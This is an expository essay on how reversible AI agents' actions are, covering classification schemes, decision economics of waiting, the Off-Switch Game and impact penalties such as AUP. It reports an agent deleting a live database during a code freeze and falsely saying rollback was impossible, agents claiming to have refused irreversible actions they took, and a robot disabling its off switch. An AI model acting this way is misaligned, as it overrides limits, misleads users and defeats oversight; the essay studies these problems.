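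The evidence for this scheme is limited. Waghmare and Sufi designed it and drafted the labels with AI help. Sufi, the only reviewer, approved an AI's suggestions in batches for 139 of the 148 ratings. They acknowledge that the match of 75 in 148 therefore measures neither accuracy nor agreement between independent judges. They ran their recovery experiments on small artificial files and databases, and they do not claim that the scheme reduces harm in practice.

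In eight cases from those experiments, an agent edited a file, someone else edited it afterwards, and the researchers then restored the saved original. This brought back every original byte but erased the other person's work every time. A method that removed only the agent's edit kept the later work when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it stopped without changing the file.

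The same thing happened with a database. The agent created a table, someone added a row to it, and deleting the table returned the database to its original state but destroyed the row. In Git, which programmers use to track versions of their work, a standard undo command removed a colleague's newer entry from the history and left the agent's mistake in place. Deleting the table was a perfect reversal by the planning definition but a bad one for the person who had added the row, so the last of the five questions covers people who have relied on a change as well as those who have seen it.

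### What better planning can and cannot change

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, April 2026) gives a simpler scheme for classifying actions when users change their minds while an agent is working. An idempotent action, in the paper's sense, only reads information. A reversible action has an exact inverse, so doing the action and then its inverse leaves things as they were. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action can produce an acceptable result. An irreversible action has no compensation, or only a prohibitively expensive one.

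These four classes roughly match R0, R1, R2 and R4, with no separate class for recovery that needs another person's help. The schemes also differ on messages. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi treat intended delivery to an outsider as irreversible. A correction is enough if the email gave the wrong time for lunch, but the stricter label fits better when the harm comes from someone knowing what the message said.

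The paper's central claim is that no algorithm can avoid the work of undoing an action once the agent has taken it. If a user's new wish conflicts with a compensable action, the agent has to carry out the compensation. If it conflicts with an irreversible one, such as sending an email, the agent can't fully satisfy the new wish, however good its planner is. Only better tools or a different order of work can reduce the problem, for example by adding a way to cancel or by leaving irreversible steps until later.

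The claim is true because it follows directly from the definitions, but it applies only to actions already taken. Before acting, a good planner can choose reversible tools and put off irreversible steps, which is one of the remedies Zhai and colleagues recommend. They also claim that if a share ρ of the available tools is reversible or read-only, an agent that takes n steps should expect at least (1 − ρ)n steps with unavoidable costs. With ρ = 0.75 and 20 steps, that would be at least five. But this holds only if the agent uses the remaining tools at least as often as their share of the available tools, and a careful agent could use them less.

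Researchers tested a method that goes back to just before the earliest costly step that conflicts with the user's new wish. On simulated tasks such as planning a trip, an AI judge gave its results an average of 3.07 out of 5, compared with 3.17 for starting again. The method discarded less than one completed step per run, while starting again discarded more than eleven. An agent that knew the user's final wish from the start scored 3.79. The tools were simulated and came with labels, so the experiment did not test whether an agent can tell which real actions are reversible.

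### Three requests after a quarrel

Suppose the quarrel was worse, and the woman tells the assistant to delete the photographs in an album she shares with her family, block her brother, and post a public statement about what he did.

If the album holds the only copies and the service erases them immediately, the deletion is R4. If the assistant first saves a complete copy that the woman can restore herself, the deletion may be R1 for as long as the copy lasts. If the only other copies belong to a cousin, it is R3, because recovery depends on the cousin's help. If the pictures would come back without the family's comments, it is R2 at best, and only if she would accept that loss.

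Other people may also notice that the pictures are gone. Under Waghmare and Sufi's current rule, incidental notifications don't count, and the test is whether the actor can restore the album, though they say this boundary needs clearer guidance. In a family quarrel, the assistant should count such notifications, because her brother's discovery that she deleted pictures of him may do more lasting damage than the loss of the files.

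Blocking him looks like the easiest action to reverse, since she can unblock him with one tap. Zhai and colleagues would probably call it reversible, because they give setting and unsetting a flag as an example. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to access in R3. Which label fits better depends on what happens while he is blocked. If she unblocks him before morning and he never tried to reach her, there is little to restore. If he tried to tell her that their father was in hospital, unblocking him cannot change the fact that she didn't hear from him that night. If the service also removes him from her contacts, she may need him to accept a new request.

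The public statement is R4 as soon as it reaches readers, because they will still know what it said if she deletes the post. Showing it to fewer people would limit the damage but not change the class, because one reader is enough for a disclosure. The class would be lower only if the statement had not yet gone out, for instance if it were still a draft. Under Zhai and colleagues' scheme, it might count as compensable if a correction or apology would be good enough, but she can hardly know that before she sees how people react.

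These labels don't measure how serious an action is. A post that says she will miss her brother's birthday and a post that accuses him of theft are both R4. Waghmare and Sufi warn that reversibility does not replace a judgement of severity, and that an action can cause serious harm even when someone can compensate for it later.

The assistant should classify the three orders separately, because the statement would otherwise make the whole request R4 and delay the block too. But it has to check how the orders affect one another. If the statement announces that she has blocked her brother, she can no longer lift the block before he finds out.

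### Many small steps

A controller could do irreversible damage through a series of reversible steps. Suppose it manages the woman's messages and calendar after the quarrel. It mutes the family chat, moves her brother's emails out of her inbox, declines an invitation, and suggests other plans for the holidays. She could undo any of these in seconds. Three years later, her nephews barely know her and her relatives have stopped inviting her. She can still change every setting back, but this won't restore the lost years or change her family's new habits.

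POLAR's scoring rule would not capture this, because it gives a sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step, so two hundred changes that each score 0.9 still score 0.9 together. Even the purely technical risk can add up. If each of two hundred undo operations independently had a 99% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only about 13%.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes this kind of risk as a pattern over time that depends on what a system repeats, what it omits and how earlier actions affect later decisions. A record of the interactions captures only part of that pattern. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) notes that harm can build up without any single event crossing a detectable threshold, so checking each interaction separately isn't enough. It recommends research on how much a system narrows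 people's actual choices compared with those they would have had without it. For one person, a simple version would be to compare her situation with a fixed starting point, such as the week before the quarrel, because a controller that compares each week only with the previous one will keep finding small changes.

A step's class can also depend on the steps before it. Reading a private file changes nothing, and sending a message may be harmless, but an agent that does both can leak the file. Waghmare and Sufi's software can therefore classify sending as R4 once the agent has read data in the same session, unless the destination is on an approved list.

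*Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* points out that if a group keeps getting the chance to take a hard-to-reverse step, and the probability of taking it never falls below some positive minimum, the group will almost certainly take it eventually. The same applies to the woman if her archive has a button for permanent deletion, because she can change her mind after deciding not to press it but not after pressing it. If there is a 1% chance each month that she presses it in a bad mood, the chance that she does so within ten years is about 70%.

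### When only the AI can undo it

In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, an action can be R1 if the party that took it, which may be the AI, can restore the earlier state. It makes a large difference to the woman whether she can restore the album herself or has to ask. If only the AI can restore it, the value of the option to undo is limited by how likely the AI is to cooperate later. For example, if getting the album back would be worth 100 to her and there is a 60% chance that the AI will restore it when she asks, the option is worth at most 60.

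The controller may also be least likely to cooperate when she most needs it to, because she will ask for the album back when she disagrees with the controller, which may then dismiss her request as a mistake. She can also lose the ability to undo the action for ordinary reasons, for instance if the company retires the model or she loses her account.

She may also depend on the AI to tell her whether an action can be undone. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. In posts reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that the agent had told him a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked. The Stack quotes a description of the rollback feature that includes database changes. According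 to Fortune (2025), Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate test and live databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode for the agent.

If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover. Falsely telling a person that something is gone can end their chance to reconsider as effectively as deleting it.

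Agents' reports can be wrong in the other direction too. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, describes agents that carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, found that agents may also say too little. In one of their tasks, a user asks an agent to cancel a reservation under a certain name, and the search shows one reservation but reports two matches. They accept the agent cancelling first, as long as it tells the user about the other match while the user can still reverse the cancellation.

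When they told thirteen older models that such actions were reversible and gave them a tool for restoring the record, the models that had previously held back acted more often. Twelve acted despite the second match, and eleven of these told the user about it in at most half the cases. The newest models were not included in this test, but the result shows why labeling an action "reversible" can make things worse if the agent takes the label as permission to act and the user never learns that there is something to undo.

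The woman should therefore have a way to restore the photographs without the assistant, such as a copy on a drive or in an account that the assistant cannot change. She can test it on the first evening by restoring one picture herself.

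## Deciding whether waiting is worth its cost

Keeping a spare copy of some photographs takes very little effort, so the assistant can do it even if the woman will probably never want them back. Other requests have no easy reversible version. Suppose a man whose wife died in the spring tells his assistant to accept an offer for the family house. He is unlikely to get the house back after the sale. He can keep the choice open by waiting, but he might lose the buyer.

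The assistant has to weigh what the person could learn by waiting against what he would lose. In the 1970s, economists worked out how to make this comparison for decisions about wild land.

### Quasi-option value

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and separate work by Henry the same year showed that the usual way of comparing costs and benefits goes wrong when a choice is irreversible and the planner will know more later. Fisher and Hanemann's *Option Value* (1989) presents the argument in a simple two-period form.

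In the first period, a planner either develops a piece of land or preserves it. Development is permanent, but a planner who preserves the land can choose again in the second period. The planner knows the first-period benefits, but the second-period benefits depend on an unknown, θ, such as whether a wild plant on the land turns out to be useful.

Let B₁(0) and B₁(1) be the first-period benefits of preserving and developing, and B₂(0, θ) and B₂(1, θ) the second-period benefits. E stands for the average over the possible values of θ. Developing now is worth

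V(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

If the planner preserves the land and finds out θ before choosing again, preserving is worth

V_learn(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

If the planner preserves the land but finds out nothing, it is worth

V_no(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

The last two lines differ only in the order of E and max. A planner who learns θ can pick the better use of the land in each case, while one who learns nothing has to pick the use that is better on average. The first planner can always copy the second, so V_learn(0) is never smaller than V_no(0). The difference between these two values is the quasi-option value, the part of the value of keeping a choice open that comes from learning before an irreversible decision.

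V(1) is the same whether or not the planner learns anything, because nobody can act on the knowledge once the land is built over. A planner who ignores later learning therefore undervalues preservation but not development, and will sometimes develop land that would have been better left alone for now.

The quasi-option value is zero if the planner learns nothing, since V_learn(0) and V_no(0) are then equal. It is also zero if what the planner learns could not change the decision.

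Fisher and Hanemann use the example of a wild relative of corn from the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, which breeders hoped to use to produce corn that grows back every year. With partly invented figures, they put the expected future benefits at $3.111 billion for developing the land and $0.763 billion for preserving it. The quasi-option value is still $0.328 billion. A planner who accounts for learning should therefore develop the land only if the immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than this amount, while one who ignores learning would develop it for any positive difference.

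They assume that the planner can learn by studying the land while it is still wild. Waiting would not help if people could learn the value of a choice only by making it.

### The family house

Judged by what the man would want on reflection, the sale is worth +10 to him if he would endorse it and −20 if he would not, and keeping the house is worth 0. The assistant thinks there is a 0.8 chance that he would endorse the sale, so accepting the offer tonight has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

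Waiting a month costs 1, because he badly wants the matter settled. The offer lapses during that month with probability q, and then he keeps the house. If the offer is still there, his reflection has given a clear answer with probability r. With a clear answer he sells only if he endorses the sale, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. Without one, the assistant knows no more than it did before and accepts the offer, which is worth 4. Waiting is therefore worth

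(1 − q)[8r + 4(1 − r)] − 1 = (1 − q)(4 + 4r) − 1

If the seller is certain to reach a clear answer (r = 1), waiting is worth 8(1 − q) − 1. This is more than the value of selling now, which is 4, only if q is under 3/8. If the buyer is certain to wait (q = 0), waiting is worth 3 + 4r, which is more than 4 only if r is over 1/4. With q = 0.2 and r = 0.5, waiting is worth 0.8 × 6 − 1 = 3.8, so selling now is slightly better.

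| Chance that the offer lapses | Waiting wins if the chance of a clear answer is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 |
| 0.375 or more | no value is high enough |

The same condition can be written so that the quasi-option value stands on one side. Waiting wins if

4r(1 − q) > 1 + 4q

The left side is the quasi-option value. A clear answer is worth 4 because it avoids a 0.2 chance of losing 20, and the man gets this benefit only if he reaches an answer while the offer still stands. The right side is the cost of delay, which is his frustration plus the risk of losing a sale worth 4. With q = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the quasi-option value is 1.6 and the cost of delay is 1.8. So acting now can be better even when the quasi-option value is well above zero.

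Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the general rule. Acting now is best only if it is worth more than the quasi-option value plus the value of being able to act later without having learned anything. He also warns that the finance literature uses "option value" for something else, namely how much the best available plan improves when delay is allowed. A designer who takes a formula from one literature and a number from the other will get the wrong answer. In the house example with q = 0 and r = 1, waiting is worth 7 and selling now is worth 4, so the finance measure is 3, but the quasi-option value is 4. With q = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the finance measure is zero.

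The result also depends heavily on the assistant's 0.8 probability that the man would endorse the sale. If that were 0.95, a clear answer would have only a 0.05 chance of avoiding a loss of 20, so its value would be 1, which only just covers the cost of waiting even if the buyer is certain to wait. At 0.97, waiting would never be worthwhile. An overconfident assistant will therefore conclude that it needn't wait. The designer could require the assistant to start from a figure that other people can check, such as how often recently widowed people regret selling their homes.

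The value of r is also uncertain, partly because it depends on whether he uses the month to think about the house.

### When the argument for flexibility weakens or reverses

Arrow and Fisher's result and Henry's apply to all-or-nothing choices, such as selling a house, and to choices whose benefits grow in proportion to the amount chosen. But the man might also ask the assistant to give some of his savings to his children this year, in any amount he chooses. Expecting to know more next year about what he will need doesn't always mean he should give less now, though it seems natural that it would.

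Epstein published a general test in 1980, which Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) explain in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*. Let J(x, π) be the value of the best future the man can expect if he gives away x now and later holds beliefs π about his needs. The slope of J with respect to x measures how much that value changes if he gives slightly more today. Better information doesn't change his beliefs on average, but it spreads out the beliefs he might end up with. If the slope is a concave function of π, this spread lowers its average value, and he should give no more than he would without the prospect of learning. If the slope is convex, he should give at least as much. If it is neither, the test is inconclusive.

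*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) shows how the prospect of learning can be a reason to take more risk now. It considers people who consume something that may be toxic, where the harm depends on the total amount consumed over time. People who expect to learn how toxic it is can cut back later if the news is bad, which gives them a reason to consume more today. However, their later consumption will now depend on the news, which makes their future riskier and gives them a reason to be careful today.

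In this model, better information leads to earlier precautions only if people's "prudence" is more than twice their risk aversion. Prudence measures how much more people save when their future income becomes riskier. For a common family of utility functions, where a single number γ measures aversion to risks proportional to wealth, the condition holds only if γ is below 1. People with γ above 1 should consume more now if they expect to learn more later.

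Economists disagree about how often the argument for flexibility fails. Narain and colleagues argue that the condition given by Gollier and colleagues is sufficient but not necessary, so the argument can hold when the condition does not. They think the exceptions are rather special and probably unimportant in practice. Gollier and Treich (2012), in *Option Value and Precaution*, are more sceptical and say the advice to stay flexible has "a weak economic basis" because other effects can outweigh the benefit of flexibility. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* offers a condition that is easier to apply, under which the argument holds if information is worth more to people who have more flexibility. The house example meets this condition, because a clear answer is worth 4 to the man while he can still refuse the offer and nothing after he has sold.

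A more serious problem arises when waiting is irreversible too. Governments that delay cutting emissions may cause climate damage that nobody can undo, but those that build expensive equipment to cut emissions can't get the money back if the damage turns out to be small. The prospect of learning more can therefore be a reason to emit less today or a reason to invest less in pollution control, a tension Kolstad (1996) analyses in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*. In an earlier model, which Pindyck (1998) summarises in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Kolstad found that faster learning always favours lower emissions now if governments can recover the full cost of the policy. If they can't, faster learning could favour either lower or higher emissions now.

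Pindyck's own model shows how strong the case for delay can be. In it, a government can pay a fixed, unrecoverable cost to stop emissions for good, while the harm done by each unit of pollution changes unpredictably over time. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation gives a level of harm at which the government should act. Uncertainty multiplies that level by γ/(γ − 1), where γ (a different number from the one above) is greater than 1 and falls as uncertainty rises. With a discount rate of 4% a year, no expected trend in the harm and a volatility of 20% a year, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the harm is twice as large as the ordinary calculation requires. But Bauer, Mcisaac and Hallegatte (2024), in *How Delayed Learning about Climate Uncertainty Impacts Decarbonization*, recommend the opposite under different assumptions. In their model, governments learn late how much carbon they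 can still emit, and adjusting investment is costly, so they should invest earlier than if they knew the limit from the start.

Telling a controller to keep options open doesn't help when every available action closes one. Suppose the man has paid a deposit on a flat near his daughter, which he will lose unless he sells the house. The deposit is worth 5 to him, and he is certain to reach a clear answer within the month. If he then decides to keep the house, he loses the deposit, so a clear answer is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7. If the offer lapses, he is left with −5. Waiting is worth 7(1 − q) − 5q − 1, which is more than 4 only if q is under 1/6. Without the deposit, the limit was 3/8. An assistant that treated the sale as the only irreversible event would therefore wait too often.

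### When an AI gains by leaving the decision to the person

So far, the assistant has been deciding whether to wait for the man's answer, assuming that a clear answer is correct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an AI trying to do what is best for a person should let that person overrule it, including when the person makes mistakes.

In their game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. It doesn't know U but has beliefs about it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or tell the human what it intends to do and wait. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's incentive to wait is

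Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

where π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead when its value is U. The first term is the value of leaving the decision to the human, and the second is the value of the robot's best choice on its own.

If a perfectly rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, Δ is never below zero, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks U could be either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value. If the human switches the robot off, the robot can infer that the action would have been bad, so it has no reason to prevent this. In the house example, U is 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, so Δ is 8 − 4 = 4. This equals the quasi-option value calculated earlier for a clear answer when the buyer is certain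 to wait.

The gain shrinks as the human's judgement becomes less reliable. To model this, they use the model of random mistakes that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise, here for a choice between two options:

π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β))

where β now measures noise instead of reliability. At β = 0 the human is perfectly rational, and as β grows the decision approaches a coin toss. The human is least reliable when the stakes are small. Applied to the house, the formula gives:

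| Noise (β) | Chance that he approves a good sale | Chance that he approves a bad sale | Gain from leaving it to him (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 4.0 |
| 5 | 88% | 2% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 73% | 12% | 1.4 |
| 20 | 62% | 27% | −0.1 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | −2.0 |

These figures leave out the loss from waiting, which would reduce each gain by another 1. In the coin-toss case, the assistant does worse than if it had never asked, because it has to follow an uninformative answer. In the earlier calculation, an unclear answer did no such harm because the assistant went back to its original plan. A designer therefore has to distinguish an owner who can't decide from one who decides badly.

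When the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to approve an action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot gains more from asking if it is very uncertain and the human is good at telling good actions from bad ones. It loses more if it already expects the action to be clearly good or clearly bad and the human often overrules it. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions of normal distributions and this particular kind of noise, and finds that the robot's choice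 depends on only five statistics.

The result gives a confident controller a reason to overrule people. If the assistant is 97% sure that the man would endorse the sale, then at β = 5 the gain from leaving the decision to him is about −0.6. He would approve 88% of good sales and only 2% of bad ones, but good sales are so likely that wrongly refusing some of them loses more than preventing bad ones saves.

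A designer can't solve this by making the AI as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty makes the AI more willing to accept correction but less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. They recommend matching the AI's uncertainty to how much it really doesn't know.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) used machine-learning methods to test how uncertainty affects whether a robot defers to a human. They ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a simulated human's preferences from 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that used only its best estimate of the preferences never left the decision to the human, but robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did, even when they calculated it only approximately. Benavoli and colleagues also show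 that if asking has a downside and the robot is certain what the human wants, it will never ask, even if the human is perfectly rational.

The original game is also limited because the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide for itself. A controller that can predict the man's reflective preference from his messages and medical records has such a source. If the designer wants the man to make the final decision even then, the controller needs a separate rule requiring it, because the value of his information won't always be enough to justify deferring to him.

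### Comparing the options without a common scale

All these calculations put everything on one scale. The man's frustration during the month counts as 1 and a sale he would reject on reflection counts as −20. But the conflict is about whether his present want or his reflective preference should count, and how much. Setting these two numbers means deciding how many months of frustration are as bad as one regretted sale, and it isn't clear who could have the authority to decide that.

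The objection is right, but it applies to less of the calculation than it might seem. The +10, the −20 and the 0 all come from his reflective preference. In this example, only the cost of waiting comes from his present want. If we call that cost c instead of setting it to 1, waiting wins when

c < 4r(1 − q) − 4q

If the buyer is certain to wait and the man is certain to reach a clear answer, c has to be less than 4. The assistant then only needs to judge whether a month of frustration is less than a fifth as bad as losing the house against his considered wishes. This still compares the two preferences, but much more roughly, and many people would find the judgment easy. With q = 0.2 and r = 0.5, c has to be less than 0.8, so the month has to be less than one twenty-fifth as bad as losing the house, which is much harder to judge.

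The man could also help set the value. Fisher and Hanemann suggest asking a planner how much they would pay for information that arrives before the second decision, provided they keep the land wild until then. The assistant could ask the man how much he would take off the price in return for a month to think, or how much more the buyer would have to offer for him to give up that month. Fisher and Hanemann point out that the two answers can differ. If he would pay $2,000 for the month but wants $10,000 to give it up, the assistant should treat the value as a range rather than a single figure.

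Ranges for q and r are often enough to decide. If the assistant thinks that q is between 0 and 0.1 and r is between 0.6 and 0.9, waiting is worth between 4.76 and 6.6. Selling now is worth 4, so waiting is better throughout these ranges. If q is between 0.1 and 0.3 and r is between 0.4 and 0.8, waiting is worth between 2.92 and 5.48, so either choice could be better. The next step is to ask the buyer to agree in writing to hold the offer for a month. If the buyer agrees, q falls to zero and waiting is worth at least 4.6, which is more than selling now.

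When the assistant can't narrow the range, it needs a rule for acting on it. Benavoli and colleagues consider a human who can't tell two options apart, so that leaving the decision to them has a set of possible values instead of one. Under their cautious rule, the robot leaves the decision to the human only if the lowest value in the set is at least as good as the robot's best alternative. Under their lenient rule, only the highest value has to be that good. If we treat the range from 2.92 to 5.48 in the same way, the cautious rule favours selling now and the lenient rule favours waiting. The designer should choose between the rules before anyone knows which one suits the controller.

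The assistant can also avoid a common scale by giving each option two scores and rejecting any option that another dominates. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. In the following example, the man is certain to reach a clear answer within the month, and the offer has a one-in-four chance of lapsing if nobody asks the buyer to hold it. The scores for his present want are made up, and only their order matters.

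| Option | Score by his present want | Score by his reflective preference |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the offer tonight | 3 | 4 |
| Get the buyer to hold the offer for a month | 2 | 8 |
| Wait without asking the buyer | 1 | 6 |
| Refuse the offer | 0 | 0 |

The assistant can rule out refusing the offer, because every other option is better by both scores. It can also rule out waiting without asking the buyer, because getting the buyer to hold the offer is better by both. This leaves selling tonight and getting the buyer to hold the offer, and neither dominates the other. As long as the seller wants to sell tonight, no form of waiting can dominate selling tonight.

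Benavoli and colleagues get a similar result when the human has several utilities that can't be combined. If the human is rational and the robot is uncertain, no other option dominates deferring to the human. If the human makes mistakes, another option always dominates deferring when the robot is certain, but when the robot is uncertain, whether one does depends on the case. They expect a robot would ask more often if it had to learn several utilities, because it would be less certain of them, but they haven't shown this.

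The assistant can describe the two remaining options to the man in his own terms. He can sell tonight, with perhaps a one-in-five chance that he will regret it, or live with the uncertainty for another month while the buyer holds the offer. He can choose without putting numbers on either preference. He may also know something that changes the calculation, for example that he can't sleep in the house.

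## Choosing an action that serves the want and keeps options open

Once the assistant knows which actions the woman could undo, it has to choose one that still gives her what she asked for. After the quarrel, she told it to delete her brother's photographs from the family album, block him and post a public statement about what he did. All three actions have ordinary substitutes.

### Five substitutes and what they withhold

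| Substitute | In the quarrel | What she doesn't get |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | Move the photographs to a place where she can restore them | The knowledge that they no longer exist |
| Trial | Block her brother for a week | A settled end to contact |
| Draft | Write the statement with her and save it | Readers |
| Partial step | Remove the photographs from her phone but leave the family album alone | Their removal from her relatives' view |
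| Hold | Schedule the statement for tomorrow evening, with a way to cancel it | Its effect tonight |

The assistant has to work out whether a substitute leaves out the part she cared about. If she wants to stop seeing her brother's face, the archive gives her almost everything. A draft helps if she mainly needed to put her anger into words, but if she wanted her relatives to read those words, saving a draft is close to refusing. The assistant should also tell her what the substitute leaves out, or she may believe it has done exactly what she asked.

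A draft and a held statement can contain the same text, but if she does nothing, the draft stays unposted and the held statement goes out on schedule. The hold is closer to what she ordered but riskier, because she may change her mind and fail to cancel it in time.

A partial step works better for the photographs than for the statement, because even a single reader would remember the statement. If she deletes the pictures from her phone, they will still be in the album and her relatives won't notice.

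When no substitute is clearly best, the assistant has to weigh how well each option serves her now against how much it might harm her later. Research on low-impact AI offers a way to calculate this tradeoff.

### Early impact penalties

A designer who tells a robot to carry a box across a room may forget to add that it shouldn't break the vase on the way. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, offered attainable utility preservation (AUP), the penalty that Turner defended in the debate about the bucket, as a general protection against such omissions. It has four steps:

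1. The designer gives the agent a reward R for its task and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random.
2. For each action a in a situation s, the agent estimates Qᵢ(s, a), the most reward it could expect for auxiliary goal i if it took that action and then pursued only that goal.
3. It makes the same estimate for doing nothing, written ∅.
4. It adds up the differences, scales them, multiplies by a weight λ and subtracts the result from its task reward.

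R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Suppose a factory robot gets a reward of 1 for a delivery and has two auxiliary goals, worth 10 and 6 if it does nothing. A shortcut would damage a machine and change these values to 4 and 7. The changes total 7, and dividing by the original total of 16 gives a scaled penalty of 0.44. With λ at 0.67, the default in the paper, the shortcut is worth 1 − 0.67 × 0.44, or about 0.71. A detour that changed each goal by only 0.5 would be worth 0.96, so the robot should take it unless the delay reduces its reward by more than 0.25.

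Turner and colleagues made AUP penalise gains as well as losses to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. An agent that is about to be shut down could pursue almost any goal better by staying on, and a penalty that counts only losses would not deter it from doing so.

An earlier method, relative reachability, counts only losses. It measures how much an action reduces the agent's ability to reach each possible state of the world, compared with if the agent had never acted.

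*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) instead proposes rewarding the agent for staying able to do tasks it might be asked to do next. A task it could finish in n steps is worth γⁿ, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.9, a task two steps away is worth 0.81. If the agent's action leaves the task five steps away, the task's value falls to 0.59.

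On its own, this reward encourages meddling. An agent might take food from a person who is about to eat it, because some future task could involve the food. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the agent with an imaginary copy that has done nothing since the start. The agent gets credit for a task only once both could have finished it. Making a task quicker to finish than it would have been anyway adds no reward, but making it slower still reduces the reward. In worlds without chance events, this produces the same incentives as relative reachability.

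### What the experiments found

Turner and colleagues compared AUP with relative reachability and an ordinary learning agent in five small grid worlds:

| What the agent should avoid | AUP | Relative reachability | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Bumping into a person | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Disabling its off switch | Passed | Failed | Failed |
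| Saving a vase, then putting it back where it will break | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Stopping a pallet that was moving towards a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The failures came from particular design choices. A version of AUP that counted only losses failed the off-switch test and passed the rest. A version that compared each outcome with never having acted failed only the vase test. After taking the vase off the conveyor belt, it was penalized for as long as the vase stayed intact, because the vase would have fallen off the belt if it had never acted. It could end the penalty by putting the vase back. The full version avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used the same design choices.

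Comparing step by step can leave an agent with no reason to prevent harm that its earlier action will cause. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that has to open a door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for this when it opens the door. But once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing further, so it has no reason to close the door. The researchers recommend comparing with inaction from the beginning instead.

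The same mistake could lead to the woman losing her photographs. Suppose the assistant moves them to a folder that the service empties after thirty days. On the second day, the photographs are already set to be deleted unless someone acts, so a step-by-step penalty gives the assistant no reason to rescue them. A penalty based on a comparison with the evening before the quarrel would give it a reason.

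The future-tasks experiments also show why "avoid irreversible actions" is a poor rule by itself. In one test, the agent had to push a box out of its way, and pushing it in either direction made it impossible to return to the exact starting position. An agent rewarded for being able to return lost that reward either way, so it took the quicker route and wedged the box in a corner. The future-tasks agent pushed the box to a spot where it could still be moved. The exact method avoided every side effect in the three tests where Krakovna and colleagues could run it. An approximation that needed less computation was less reliable, causing about one side effect per round in the largest test, compared with three for an agent with no penalty.

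*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in a harder setting called SafeLife, which has billions of possible states and patterns of living cells that grow, die and disturb one another. The agent earned its reward by building or removing certain patterns, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green cells that did not affect its reward. AUP used only one auxiliary goal, which the agent generated from its own random exploration.

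| Task | Side effects compared with the same agent without a penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

A simpler penalty for any change from the starting state protected the green cells better in two of the tasks where little moved by itself. But where new cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty usually wandered and earned no reward.

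These results are encouraging for objects that matter to many goals. The photographs, like the widow's bath water, matter to few, so the designer has to add "she may want these pictures" to the goals.

### Penalising an action instead of a plan

Krasheninnikov and colleagues adapted AUP for an agent that is still learning what a person wants. Their measure of impact is

Impact(s, a) = E_r[max(Q_r(s, ∅) − Q_r(s, a), 0)]

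where E_r averages over the reward functions the person might have. The agent then chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − λ · Impact(s, a)

This differs from AUP in two ways. It counts only losses, so it doesn't penalize an action for making some possible want easier to satisfy. It also applies the penalty when the agent picks its next action, rather than including it in the reward the agent uses for planning.

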